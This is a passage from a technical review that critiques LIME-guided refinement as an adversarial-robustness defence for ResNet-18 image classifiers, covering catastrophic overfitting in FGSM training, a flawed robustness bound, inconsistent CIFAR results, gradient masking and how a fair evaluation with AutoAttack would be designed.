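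The comparison with the reference model reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In the first round, it flags only the grass. If retraining works, the grass has a low score in the second round, so the method no longer masks it or penalises its gradient. The network can then relearn the shortcut. Similarly, when Ross and colleagues repeatedly penalised whatever the previous networks had used, some later networks went back to the decoy patches.

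A simple fix would be to keep penalising a feature once the method has flagged it, even if its score has dropped.

### How single-step adversarial training collapses

FGSM takes one full-size step from the original image, so it finds the worst perturbation only if the loss keeps rising along that step. Suppose the loss is 0.1 at the original image, 4 halfway along the step and 0.1 at the end. FGSM lands at the end, where the network classifies the image correctly, while PGD can stop halfway and fool it. Training on the endpoint doesn't lower the loss at the halfway point.

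*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) found that FGSM training can suddenly produce networks like this, and called the failure *catastrophic overfitting*. The table shows the paper's CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 8/255, tested against PGD with 50 steps and 10 random restarts.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
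| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD with seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Both LIME papers use the first row's form of FGSM, which starts from the original image and takes a step equal to the whole budget.

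The collapse is easy to miss because the training attack keeps failing. In an experiment by Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% around epoch 23, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. They traced the failure to a loss of *local linearity*, which they measured by comparing the direction of the gradient at an image with its direction at a random point $\eta$ within the budget:

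$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)\big]$$

The value is 1 if the loss is linear throughout the budget, in which case FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly. The value dropped sharply at the collapse.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked catastrophic overfitting more closely by saving a ResNet-18 every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, its accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while its clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Its robust accuracy under a weaker PGD attack with three small steps rose to 86%, which was as misleading as the FGSM result.

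Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout the collapse. Moving in a straight line from this average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness. Because the training loss is nearly flat along this line, its gradient does little to move the weights back toward the average.

### The risk for LIME-guided refinement

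The risk of collapse depends strongly on the training budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that plain FGSM training works up to about 6/255 on CIFAR-10. The LIME papers test budgets of 0.01 and 0.03, which are about 2.6/255 and 7.7/255. Training would probably be safe at the smaller budget but might not be at the larger one. The length of training doesn't rule out collapse either, because Nayyem and colleagues show 30 epochs and the collapses described above came at around epoch 20.

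The refined CIFAR-10 network kept about 39% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.03, so it had evidently not collapsed completely. The training budget may have been small, or the clean-image term and the gradient penalty may have helped. The random seed may also have mattered, since it can affect whether a run collapses. Anyone repeating the method should measure PGD accuracy after every epoch and train with several seeds.

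### Current remedies

*SORA* (2026) sorts most of the remedies into random starts, regularisation and adaptive step sizes. Random starts require the least computation, but the first explanation of why they help is probably wrong. Wong and colleagues suggested that they expose the network to perturbations throughout the permitted range, rather than only those that change every pixel by the full budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with PGD but pushing every pixel's change to the limit. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so the variety made no difference.

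They argue that a random start works because it shortens the perturbation. A step of $1.25\varepsilon$ from a random point, clipped to the budget $\varepsilon$, has an expected Euclidean length of about $0.89\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ pixel values, compared with $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ for plain FGSM. At a budget of 8/255, plain FGSM produces the same length with a step of about 7/255. With early stopping, that shorter step reached 45.35% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start, while plain FGSM with the full step reached 36.35%. But shortening the perturbation only postpones the collapse of training, which still occurred with the recommended random start at a budget of 10/255.

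Their own remedy, GradAlign, adds a loss term that is smallest when the gradients at the image and at a random nearby point have the same direction. It prevents the collapse at larger budgets but makes training much slower.

*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares more than twenty fast methods using the same network, data and training schedule. The table shows some of its results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, averaged over three runs.

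| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 69.17% | 37.28% | 33 min |
| FGSM from a random start | 77.66% | 43.09% | 32 min |
| N-FGSM (wider random noise) | 78.59% | 47.77% | 32 min |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 47.99% | 94 min |
| LIET (removes label information during training) | 80.68% | 49.99% | 43 min |
| PGD | 85.35% | 44.33% | 116 min |
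| PGD with averaged weights | 82.36% | 50.49% | 117 min |

Plain FGSM scores above zero here because the benchmark keeps the saved network that did best under PGD on held-out images, usually one from before the collapse. Simple random starts were still unreliable, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points between runs. The best single-step methods came within about half a point of PGD with averaged weights and took less than half the time. Averaging the weights raised PGD's robust accuracy by six points, so a fair test of LIME-guided refinement must use the same averaging in both networks.

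Pan's remedy, published in November 2026, resets the weights to their running average whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value. Pan added it to a stronger single-step method that otherwise collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs. None of the four runs with resets collapsed, and their average AutoAttack accuracy was 50.45%. Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset doesn't fix plain FGSM training, where the running average eventually drifts in the same direction as the weights. Adding it to the LIME loop without changing the attack would therefore probably not be enough.

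### Attacking only the flagged features

Nayyem and colleagues offer the option of restricting FGSM to the flagged features during training:

$$x^{\mathrm{adv}}_j = \begin{cases} x_j + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\partial L / \partial x_j\big) & \text{if } j \in F \\ x_j & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This resembles Heo and colleagues' attack on marked regions, but with one step and a small budget. It trains the network to ignore small changes to the grass, while the network can still respond to changes in the dog.

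If the method flags a fifth of the 3,072 pixel values, the restricted perturbation is about 45% as long as the full one, since $\sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.45$. Training would then be less likely to collapse, by Andriushchenko and Flammarion's argument. But the network would not be trained directly against changes to the other four fifths of the values, which a real attacker can also alter.

Combining this option with masking would weaken it further. If the flagged pixels are already black, the attack can only turn them very slightly grey.

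### The cost of running LIME

LIME is probably the most expensive part of the loop. With LIME's default of 1,000 altered copies per image, explaining the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images once takes

$$50{,}000 \times 1{,}000 = 50 \text{ million}$$

forward passes, the equivalent of running the whole training set through the network 1,000 times. The loop repeats this in every round. The papers don't give their number of copies, so the true cost may have been much lower.

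We can estimate the time from Pan and Yao's measurements. Their 100 epochs of FGSM training took 1,996 seconds. Wong and colleagues note that an epoch of FGSM training takes as long as two ordinary epochs, so an ordinary epoch would take about 10 seconds. If a backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass, one forward pass over the training set takes a little over 3 seconds, and 1,000 passes take about 55 minutes. This estimate excludes the time needed to cut the images into superpixels and fit 50,000 linear models.

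The instability criterion multiplies the computation because it needs a separate LIME run for each slightly altered version of an image. With ten versions, one round takes 500 million forward passes, or about nine hours at the same speed. Scoring the images with the ResNet-50, a larger network, adds at least 50 million more passes, although these scores can be reused in later rounds. The 2024 version runs LIME on the 10,000 test images instead, which reduces the basic computation to 10 million passes a round.

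At the default number of copies, there is little reason to save compute on the attack. Replacing FGSM with seven-step PGD would make training much less likely to collapse. It raises the compute per epoch from about two ordinary epochs to eight. Over 30 epochs, that adds 180 ordinary epochs, or about 540 forward passes over the training set, roughly half the compute of one basic LIME round.

### Attribution maps as a stopping rule

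Wang and colleagues stop the loop when robustness stabilises or when the attribution maps focus consistently on regions relevant to the class. They don't define "stabilises", give a measure of focus or report how many rounds they ran. Nayyem and colleagues stop when the network reaches the desired robustness or converges.

If robustness means accuracy under FGSM, the rule could select a collapsed network, since FGSM accuracy jumps at the collapse and may then stay high. The rule should instead use accuracy under a strong PGD attack. It should also use images held out from the training set, as in Pan and Yao's benchmark, because selecting the best round on the test images inflates the final test result.

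Using the maps to decide when to stop training creates a similar problem. Suppose training has no effect on the quality of the maps, and their measured quality varies from round to round with a standard deviation of 1. The best of ten independent rounds will be about 1.5 above the average by chance. If the loop stops when the maps look good, good maps in the final network partly reflect the choice of when to stop, so they are no longer independent evidence that the network relies on the right features.

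The training loop also changes the network's attribution maps, and lower LIME scores for the grass may only mean that the network has learned to handle blank patches.

Slack and colleagues built classifiers that hid their use of race or gender from LIME, showing that LIME's maps can differ greatly from a model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues cite this work as evidence that LIME can be manipulated, but they still use LIME maps to decide when to stop the training loop. Testing the model on swapped backgrounds or planted cues would be a more independent check, provided that neither was used in training.

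### What a valid robustness bound requires

A lower bound on adversarial distortion is a distance within which no perturbation can change the prediction. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that neither attacks nor adversarial training can establish such a bound, because both only approximate the worst perturbation. Establishing one requires a limit on how fast the network's outputs can change with its input.

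Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, derive such a bound from the margin $M_k(x) = f_y(x) - f_k(x)$, the lead of the predicted class $y$ over a rival class $k$. The prediction can change only if some margin falls to zero. Along the straight line from $x$ to $x+\delta$, the margin changes by the accumulated effect of its gradient:

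$$M_k(x+\delta) = M_k(x) + \int_0^1 \nabla M_k(x+t\delta) \cdot \delta \; dt$$

By Hölder's inequality, each product inside the integral is at most $\|\nabla M_k\|_q\,\|\delta\|_p$ in size, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. For a per-pixel budget, $\|\delta\|_p$ is the largest change to any pixel value and $\|\nabla M_k\|_q$ is the sum of the absolute gradients. Let $G_k(R)$ be the largest value of this gradient norm anywhere within distance $R$ of the image. The prediction then can't change as long as

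$$\|\delta\|_p < \min\left\{\min_{k \neq y} \frac{M_k(x)}{G_k(R)},\; R\right\}$$

The cap at $R$ is necessary because the gradient could be larger further away.

### The bound in the 2026 paper

Wang and colleagues claim a similar bound with a different denominator. For a per-pixel attacker, their formula is

$$\Delta_{\min}(x) \ge \min_{k \neq y} \frac{f_y(x) - f_k(x)}{\sum_{j \notin F} \left|\partial f_y(x)/\partial x_j\right|}$$

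The derivation of the bound starts with a linear approximation of the network at $x$ and applies Hölder's inequality, which gives a reasonable first-order estimate, the margin divided by the norm of its gradient. It then takes two invalid steps, setting the gradients of the flagged features to zero and replacing the gradient of the margin with the gradient of the single logit $f_y$.

The bound assumes that the flagged gradients are small, but many small gradients can have a large sum. Suppose the margin is 1.5, the absolute gradients of the unflagged pixel values sum to 20, and 1,000 flagged pixel values have gradients of 0.01 each. For now, treat these as gradients of the margin. The formula gives $1.5/20 = 0.075$, but the flagged gradients sum to 10, so the estimate should be $1.5/30 = 0.05$. If the network is close to linear near the image, an attacker with a budget of 0.06 can change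 the prediction, although the formula implies that no perturbation below 0.075 can.

Because the formula leaves these gradients out, flagging more features also raises the bound, even if the network doesn't change. If the method flagged pixels that account for half of the remaining 20, the formula would give 0.15. If it flagged every pixel, the denominator would be zero and the network would count as perfectly robust.

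The assumption of small gradients also conflicts with the flagging rule. The bound requires every flagged feature to have a LIME score of at most $\tau$ and a gradient no larger than the gradient threshold. But the method flags features for exceeding at least one of its three thresholds, so only a feature flagged purely for instability can meet both conditions. Perhaps the bound is meant to apply after refinement, when the penalty has shrunk the gradients. But Nayyem and colleagues first write the gradient limit as a constraint on training, then replace it with a fixed-weight penalty. This penalty doesn't guarantee that any gradient falls below the limit, since a gradient can stay large if that reduces the rest of the loss enough.

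### One logit and one point

Replacing the margin's gradient with that of $f_y$ leaves out the rival class's gradient. An attacker can lower the logit for "dog", raise the logit for "cat", or do both. Suppose the absolute gradients of the "dog" logit sum to 30 over all pixels and the "cat" logit has the opposite gradient. The margin's absolute gradients then sum to 60, and the first-order estimate falls from 0.05 to 0.025. If the "dog" logit doesn't depend on the image at all but the "cat" logit depends on it strongly, the formula gives an infinite bound for a network that may be easy to fool.

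The error can also go the other way. Adding the same function of the image to every logit changes the gradient of $f_y$ but not the margins, the predictions or the true robustness.

Even the right gradient doesn't give a bound if it is measured only at $x$. Suppose the margin is 1.5 and falls at a rate of 30 for the first 0.01 of the attack, then at a rate of 60. It drops to 1.2 after the first 0.01 and to zero after another 0.02, so a perturbation of 0.03 removes it. Using the gradient at $x$ gives $1.5/30 = 0.05$, which is too high. Using the largest gradient along the path gives $1.5/60 = 0.025$, which is conservative but valid. The difference is especially important for networks trained with FGSM, because catastrophic overfitting makes the gradient change sharply within the perturbation budget.

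Wang and colleagues say their analysis draws on CLEVER, a robustness score proposed by Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. But CLEVER samples the gradient of the margin at many points around the image, then uses extreme value theory to estimate the largest value in the neighbourhood.

Even this is not a guarantee. In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) writes that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample puts a rounding step with 255 levels in front of a vulnerable network. The network behaves almost as before, but the rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so nearly every sampled gradient is zero and CLEVER gives the network a high robustness score. Wang and colleagues' formula, which uses only a single point, would fail in the same way.

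### A corrected bound and the role of LIME

A valid version for a per-pixel attacker would keep the flagged features and use the margin's gradient throughout a neighbourhood of radius $R$. Let $A_k$ be an upper limit on the sum of its absolute values over the unflagged pixels, and let $\gamma$ be an upper limit on its size at each flagged pixel, with both limits holding everywhere in the neighbourhood. The prediction can't change while

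$$\|\delta\|_\infty < \min\left\{\min_{k \neq y} \frac{M_k(x)}{A_k + |F|\,\gamma},\; R\right\}$$

With a margin of 1.5, $A_k = 20$, 1,000 flagged pixel values and $\gamma = 0.01$, this gives 0.05, provided that $R$ is at least 0.05.

These limits are hard to find for a ResNet-18. Hein and Andriushchenko derived a usable formula only for networks with one hidden layer and for another family of classifiers called kernel methods. For deeper networks, one can multiply together the largest amplification of each layer, but Brau and colleagues note that for an ordinary network the product is usually too large to give a useful guarantee. They recommend building networks from layers with a known limit on amplification and training them to have large margins, but LIME-guided refinement does neither.

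The corrected bound supports reducing gradients in general, but it gives no reason to use LIME to choose which ones. Reducing a pixel's gradient by 0.01 lowers the denominator by the same amount whether the pixel shows grass or the dog's head, and whether or not LIME flagged it. The original formula uses LIME scores only to choose which gradients to leave out, so its derivation would be no more or less valid if those pixels were chosen at random.

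Smaller gradients also don't improve the bound if the margin shrinks in proportion. Halving every logit halves both the margin and its gradient, which leaves the bound unchanged but cuts the sensitivity penalty to a quarter if $f$ is a logit. A lower penalty after training therefore doesn't alone show that the network has become more robust.

The original bound is easy to test on a trained network. One could compute the bound for each test image and run a strong PGD attack limited to perturbations slightly smaller than that bound. A single successful attack would disprove the bound for that network. Wang and colleagues report no such test and don't give the bound's value for any network they trained.

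## Measured robustness and clean accuracy of LIME-guided refinement

LIME-guided refinement could still work in practice even though its claimed bound is invalid. Nayyem et al. and Wang et al. tested it by attacking a ResNet-18 before and after refinement. Their baseline, the network before refinement, had ordinary training and no defence.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

The table gives robust accuracy, with the gain in percentage points. Where the papers differ, it shows the year.

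| Dataset and attack | Budget | Baseline | Refined | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 0.01 | 54.29% | 72.59% | 18.30 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 0.03 | 21.95% | 50.05% | 28.10 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 0.01 | 44.06% | 71.41% | 27.35 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 0.03 | 2.81% | 39.15% | 36.34 |
| CIFAR-100, FGSM | 0.01 | 30.41% | 43.55% | 13.14 |
| CIFAR-100, FGSM | 0.03 | 11.38% | 24.62% | 13.24 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD (2024) | 0.01 | 27.61% | 41.41% | 13.80 |
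| CIFAR-100, PGD (2026) | 0.01 | 23.06% | 41.96% | 18.90 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD (2024) | 0.03 | – | 19.25% | – |

These gains are much too large to be sampling noise, since with 10,000 test images the standard error of each figure is at most half a percentage point. The standard error doesn't include variation between training runs, which neither paper measures, but the refined network is clearly more robust than the baseline.

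The CIFAR-10 result for PGD at 0.03 is the most informative because it combines the stronger attack with the larger perturbation budget. The refined network's accuracy falls from about 85% on clean images to 39% under this attack, so it misclassifies more than half of the images it would otherwise classify correctly.

The two papers report different PGD accuracies on CIFAR-100. Their FGSM figures match to two decimal places, which suggests that they describe the same trained networks. In the later paper, however, the baseline's PGD accuracy is 4.55 points lower and the refined network's is 0.55 points higher. A stronger PGD attack could explain the baseline's drop, but it shouldn't make the same refined network more accurate. Refinement's gain rises from 13.8 to 18.9 points, mostly because of the baseline's lower accuracy, which Wang and colleagues don't explain.

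The PGD settings are also incomplete. Nayyem and colleagues specify 40 steps of 0.01 at a budget of 0.03 but give no step size for other budgets. If they also used steps of 0.01 at a budget of 0.01 and started from the original image, each pixel could only change by −0.01, 0 or 0.01. Such a coarse search could miss some adversarial examples.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Wang and colleagues list improved robustness "without compromising clean accuracy" among their contributions. They make weaker claims elsewhere in the paper, writing "without significantly degrading standard accuracy" when they describe the experiments and "minimal loss in clean accuracy" in the conclusion. They report no clean accuracy for either network on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100.

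Nayyem and colleagues report that clean accuracy fell from about 87% to 85% on CIFAR-10 and from about 61% to 55% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 loss is equivalent to about one in ten of the images that the baseline classified correctly. Nayyem and colleagues attribute the losses to adversarial training and the sensitivity penalty. Since most of the attack results are identical in the two papers, these losses probably apply to the networks in the later paper too.

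Even these figures may understate the loss of clean accuracy, because the baseline is weak. For an ordinary ResNet-18, Bunzel lists a clean accuracy of 93.02% on CIFAR-10, and Hou and Liu report 95.09% on CIFAR-10 and 75.42% on CIFAR-100. The LIME baseline reached only 87% on CIFAR-10 and 61% on CIFAR-100, perhaps because it was trained for only 30 epochs. The refined CIFAR-10 network is about 8 points below Bunzel's figure for an ordinary ResNet-18, close to the average loss of 7.59 points that Bunzel found for defended CIFAR-10 models.

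A baseline figure that is too low can make a defence appear to improve clean accuracy. An earlier version of Bunzel's comparison understated the clean accuracy of the undefended ResNet-18, so one defended ResNet-18 appeared to be 21 points more accurate. Correcting the baseline removed this apparent gain.

The refined LIME network may also be undertrained. Neither LIME paper includes a fair comparison, in which both networks train long enough to reach their best accuracy.

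### Implausibly high accuracy on corrupted images

The most impressive figures are for CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with noise, blur, fog and other corruptions. Wang and colleagues attacked images from 12 of its 19 corruption types. The table gives PGD accuracy for four of these types and the average over all 12.

| Corruption | Baseline, 0.01 | Refined, 0.01 | Baseline, 0.03 | Refined, 0.03 |
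|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 65.87% | 90.32% | 3.29% | 71.44% |
| Gaussian blur | 37.28% | 87.27% | 0.54% | 53.06% |
| Frost | 44.39% | 88.80% | 1.04% | 56.66% |
| Fog | 4.98% | 34.31% | 0.00% | 2.01% |
| Average of 12 | 50.47% | 84.81% | 1.79% | 60.44% |

If these results came from the same refined network as the CIFAR-10 results, corrupting the images would have made the network much harder to fool. Its accuracy under PGD attack at a budget of 0.03 would rise from 39% on clean images to 60% on corrupted ones. It would also be more accurate on noisy images under attack (90%) than on clean images with no attack (85%).

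The 2024 paper contains a more direct contradiction. Nayyem and colleagues report that, without any attack, the refined network's accuracy settled at around 70% for most image corruptions, but they also report accuracy under PGD of 90.72% for images with altered brightness and 89.32% for images with speckle noise. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so a properly run attack can't raise accuracy by 20 points. The two sets of figures must come from different networks or different test images, or one of them is wrong.

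One possible explanation is that the networks in the attack experiments had trained on corrupted images. In the related Grad-CAM study, Wang, Uddin and colleagues trained on 90,000 CIFAR-10-C images and tested on 20,000 others. CIFAR-10-C's 950,000 images are 95 versions of the same 10,000 photographs, one for each combination of corruption and severity level. If the training images were selected at random, they include an average of nine versions of each photograph, and the chance that a particular photograph has no version among them is less than 1 in 10,000.

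A network trained this way could memorise the photographs. If the training set contained noisy and blurred versions of a photograph of a dog, the network could recognise the photograph rather than the dog when shown a foggy version. It would then tend to be very confident in the right label, and its answer would be harder to change with a small attack.

The baseline results fit this explanation. At a budget of 0.01, the baseline's average FGSM accuracy is 70.30% on corrupted images but only 54.29% on clean CIFAR-10 images. An undefended network trained on clean images shouldn't score higher on corrupted ones. Still, the explanation remains a guess, because neither LIME paper describes how it divided CIFAR-10-C into training and test images. RobustBench follows the usual practice of using CIFAR-10-C only for testing.

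The two papers also report different results for the same corruption. For speckle noise under PGD at 0.01, the baseline scores 41.52% in the 2024 paper and 67.96% in the 2026 paper, while the refined network scores about 90% in both, so the gain falls from 48 points to 22. At 0.03, Nayyem and colleagues also report that the refined network's accuracy is between 64% and 71% for every corruption, but in the later table it is 53% for Gaussian blur, 57% for frost and 2% for fog.

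Until the discrepancies are resolved, the CIFAR-10-C results are not good evidence that refinement helps a network to cope with unfamiliar conditions.

### Fog and gradient masking

The refined network's results on foggy images depend almost entirely on the attack.

| Budget | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 57.69% | 34.31% |
| 0.02 | 57.08% | 7.42% |
| 0.03 | 57.48% | 2.01% |

Tripling the perturbation budget barely changes FGSM accuracy but reduces PGD accuracy almost to zero. Adversarial examples therefore exist for nearly every foggy image, but FGSM fails to find more than half of them, which is a typical sign of gradient masking. Testing with FGSM alone would make the network look robust on foggy images.

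Gradient masking can arise, for example, when a network is so confident that its gradients vanish. Suppose the logits for "dog" and "cat" are 10 and 5, so the probability of "cat" is about 0.0067. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is proportional to this probability, and FGSM can use it. Multiplying every logit by 30 changes neither the predictions nor the perturbations that fool the network. But the probability of "cat" is now about $10^{-65}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is then zero too, so FGSM leaves the image unchanged.

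Catastrophic overfitting is a better candidate to explain the fog results than vanishing gradients alone, which would also stop PGD unless it started from a random point. In this failure of FGSM training, the loss bends sharply within the perturbation budget. If Wang and colleagues trained a separate network for each corruption, the fog network may have failed this way. If they used a single network, its gradients must be particularly misleading on foggy images.

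The gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy also appears for the other corruptions, but it is smaller. At 0.03, the refined network averages 82.45% accuracy under FGSM and 60.44% under PGD across all 12 corruptions. For frost, its accuracy is 84.49% under FGSM and 56.66% under PGD. On clean CIFAR-10 images the gap is only 11 points, similar to the 10-point gap between FGSM and twenty-step PGD for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. The main CIFAR-10 result therefore shows no clear sign of gradient masking.

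### AutoAttack and adaptive attacks

PGD can also give misleading results, and they depend on the number of steps, the step size and the starting point. Researchers therefore commonly use AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and needs no tuning. An image counts as correctly classified only if none of the four attacks makes the network misclassify it.

- A version of PGD chooses its own step sizes while maximising the cross-entropy loss.
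- A second version aims at particular wrong classes and uses a loss that is unaffected by the scale of the logits.
- A third attack looks for the nearest point at which the prediction changes, then checks whether it is within the budget.
- The Square attack uses no gradients. It changes random square patches and keeps the changes that bring the network closer to an error.

In its simplest form, the loss in the second attack is

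$$-\frac{f_y - \max_{k \neq y} f_k}{f_{(1)} - f_{(3)}}$$

where $f_{(1)}$ and $f_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying every logit by 30 multiplies the top and bottom equally, so the attack still works on the overconfident network in the example. The Square attack helps to expose other kinds of gradient masking, because misleading gradients can't affect it.

AutoAttack usually gives lower robust accuracy than PGD, even for genuinely robust networks. The 2026 paper *Robust Alignment* reports that a ResNet-18 with plain PGD adversarial training has a robust accuracy of 51.81% under ten-step PGD, 50.34% under a hundred steps and 46.74% under AutoAttack. If the LIME-refined network lost a similar amount, its 39% would fall to about 35% or 36%.

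For some defences the drop is far larger. The RobustBench leaderboard includes a network trained so that its input gradients resemble natural images, an idea close to the hypothesis behind attribution-guided training. The network has a clean accuracy of 93.79% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 0.26%.

AutoAttack is the same for every defence, so a defence can still defeat it by accident. An *adaptive attack* is designed for one particular defence by someone who knows how it works. Several entries on the RobustBench leaderboard have lost accuracy to additional or adaptive attacks:

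| Defence | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the strongest activations in each layer | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| A network with a differential-equation layer | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse, which removes small variations in activations | 75.28% | 73.10% |

For k-Winners-Take-All, the improvement came mainly from running the gradient-free Square attack 30 times. For the differential-equation network, it came from adversarial examples made for the ordinary robust network underneath. The attack on MeanSparse calculated gradients using a smooth approximation of a step that has no useful gradient.

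Such failures are common. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that Athalye and colleagues circumvented seven of nine defences accepted at a major conference in 2018, and that Tramèr and colleagues later broke all thirteen of the more recent defences they examined. Adversarial training has withstood attacks much better, although it reduces clean accuracy and the robustness it provides doesn't carry over well to other kinds of attack.

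AutoAttack should run without modification on a network trained with LIME-guided refinement. The method changes how the network trains, but the finished network is an ordinary ResNet-18 with usable gradients, unless the software also masks the test images. Neither LIME paper reports an AutoAttack result.

### Comparison with adversarial training alone

The baseline is undefended, so the 36-point gain under PGD at 0.03 is the combined effect of adversarial training, masking and the sensitivity penalty. Wang and colleagues' conclusion mentions ablation studies, which remove one part of a method at a time, but the paper contains none.

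Published results for other networks give some idea of what adversarial training can achieve without LIME. All the comparison networks in the next table use ResNet-18 or a close variant, and researchers tested them with attacks of size 8/255 (about 0.031), slightly stronger than the attack on the LIME-refined network. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. The TRADES result comes from *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026).

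| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME-guided refinement | About 85% | 39.15% | – |
| PGD training (Hou and Liu) | 84.07% | 43.10% | – |
| PGD training (Pan and Yao) | 85.35% | – | 44.33% |
| FGSM from a random start (Wong and colleagues' entry on RobustBench) | 83.34% | – | 43.21% |
| TRADES | 84.02% | 50.48% | 46.98% |
| Adversarial training with better data augmentation (RobustBench) | 85.71% | – | 52.48% |

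The LIME-refined network has the lowest robust accuracy in the table, and it was tested only against PGD, while four of the other networks were tested against AutoAttack. Pan and Yao's network, the closest match, uses no attributions. It has almost the same clean accuracy, and its robust accuracy is five points higher under a tougher test. Even the 2020 FGSM method, which takes little compute, has higher robust accuracy than the LIME-refined network.

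A straight line between Hou and Liu's networks trained at 4/255 and 8/255 gives an estimated robust accuracy of about 42% at a clean accuracy of 85%. The LIME-refined network has slightly lower robust accuracy than the line gives at the same clean accuracy.

The pattern is similar on CIFAR-100. The refined network has a clean accuracy of about 55% and a PGD accuracy of 19.25% at a perturbation size of 0.03. Hou and Liu's PGD-trained network had 55.62% clean accuracy and 20.10% PGD accuracy at 8/255. TRADES did better on both measures, with 59.02% clean accuracy and 26.98% under 100-step PGD. In *SORA*, a PGD-trained ResNet-18 scored 53.39% on clean CIFAR-100 images and 22.93% under AutoAttack.

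Adversarial training alone is therefore enough to produce gains of this size. LIME may still have contributed, because the LIME networks trained for only 30 epochs with a weak attack, and the same training without LIME might have given less than 39%. Testing this requires a control network with the same training schedule, which neither paper provides.

The best defences perform much better. The current leader on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. It ranks above MeanSparse, which has a higher AutoAttack score, because RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under the best known attack. The CIFAR-100 leader has 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy.

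These aren't fair comparisons for a ResNet-18 trained on 50,000 images, because the CIFAR-10 leader is a far larger network and its training included 300 million synthetic images. Network size alone appears to matter less. In *ExGrad* (2026), plain PGD training gave an AutoAttack accuracy of 49.12% with a medium-sized network and 51.84% with a larger one.

### The unknown scale of the pixel values

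All these comparisons assume that a budget of 0.03 refers to pixel values between 0 and 1. Neither LIME paper specifies the scale, and the choice makes a large difference.

Many programs standardise images before passing them to the network, by subtracting the dataset's average colour and dividing by its standard deviation, which is about 0.25 for CIFAR-10. If the attack operates on the standardised values, a change of 0.03 corresponds to $0.03 \times 0.25 = 0.0075$ on the original scale, or about 1.9/255. A nominal budget of 0.01 would be about 0.6/255, less than one brightness step.

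The baseline results give some reason to suspect this. An undefended network usually loses nearly all its accuracy under PGD at small budgets. The undefended network of Wang, Uddin and colleagues kept about 9% at a nominal budget of 0.01 and nothing at 0.02, while the LIME baseline kept 44% at 0.01 and 2.81% at 0.03. A smaller effective budget would explain the difference, but the two networks also differ in architecture and training, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

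If the attack budget was smaller than it appears, LIME-guided refinement compares even less favourably with PGD training. The refined network would have correctly classified 39% of its test images under an attack of about 2/255, while Hou and Liu's PGD-trained network managed 43% under one four times as large. The refined network would still have improved on the baseline, since both presumably faced the same attack, but only against a much weaker attack.

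### A convincing test

A good test of LIME-guided refinement would train several versions of the same ResNet-18 for the same number of epochs, with the same attack, weight decay and weight averaging. Comparing each version with the full method would isolate the effect of one part of it.

| Comparison network | What a gain for the full method would indicate |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | The additional steps help |
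| Adversarial training with a penalty on every pixel | Choosing particular features is better than treating all pixels alike |
| The full method with random patches, equal in number and size, in place of LIME's | LIME chooses useful features |

Researchers should train each version with several random seeds and report its clean accuracy, since the usual trade-off lets a method gain robust accuracy simply by losing clean accuracy.

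The attacks should include AutoAttack on all 10,000 test images, at a budget of 8/255 on the 0-to-1 scale. Testing a range of budgets would provide a further check. At a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey, so the network must give them all the same answer and can't score above 10% on CIFAR-10. A higher score would prove that the attack had failed. Nayyem and colleagues report 17.03% accuracy under FGSM for low-contrast CIFAR-10-C images at a budget of 0.3. That budget is too small for the same argument to prove that the attack failed, but the accuracy is high enough to justify trying a stronger one.

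To find out whether refinement also helps with corruptions, researchers should train the networks only on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and report their accuracy, without an attack, on all 19 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C.

### AI agents that attack defences

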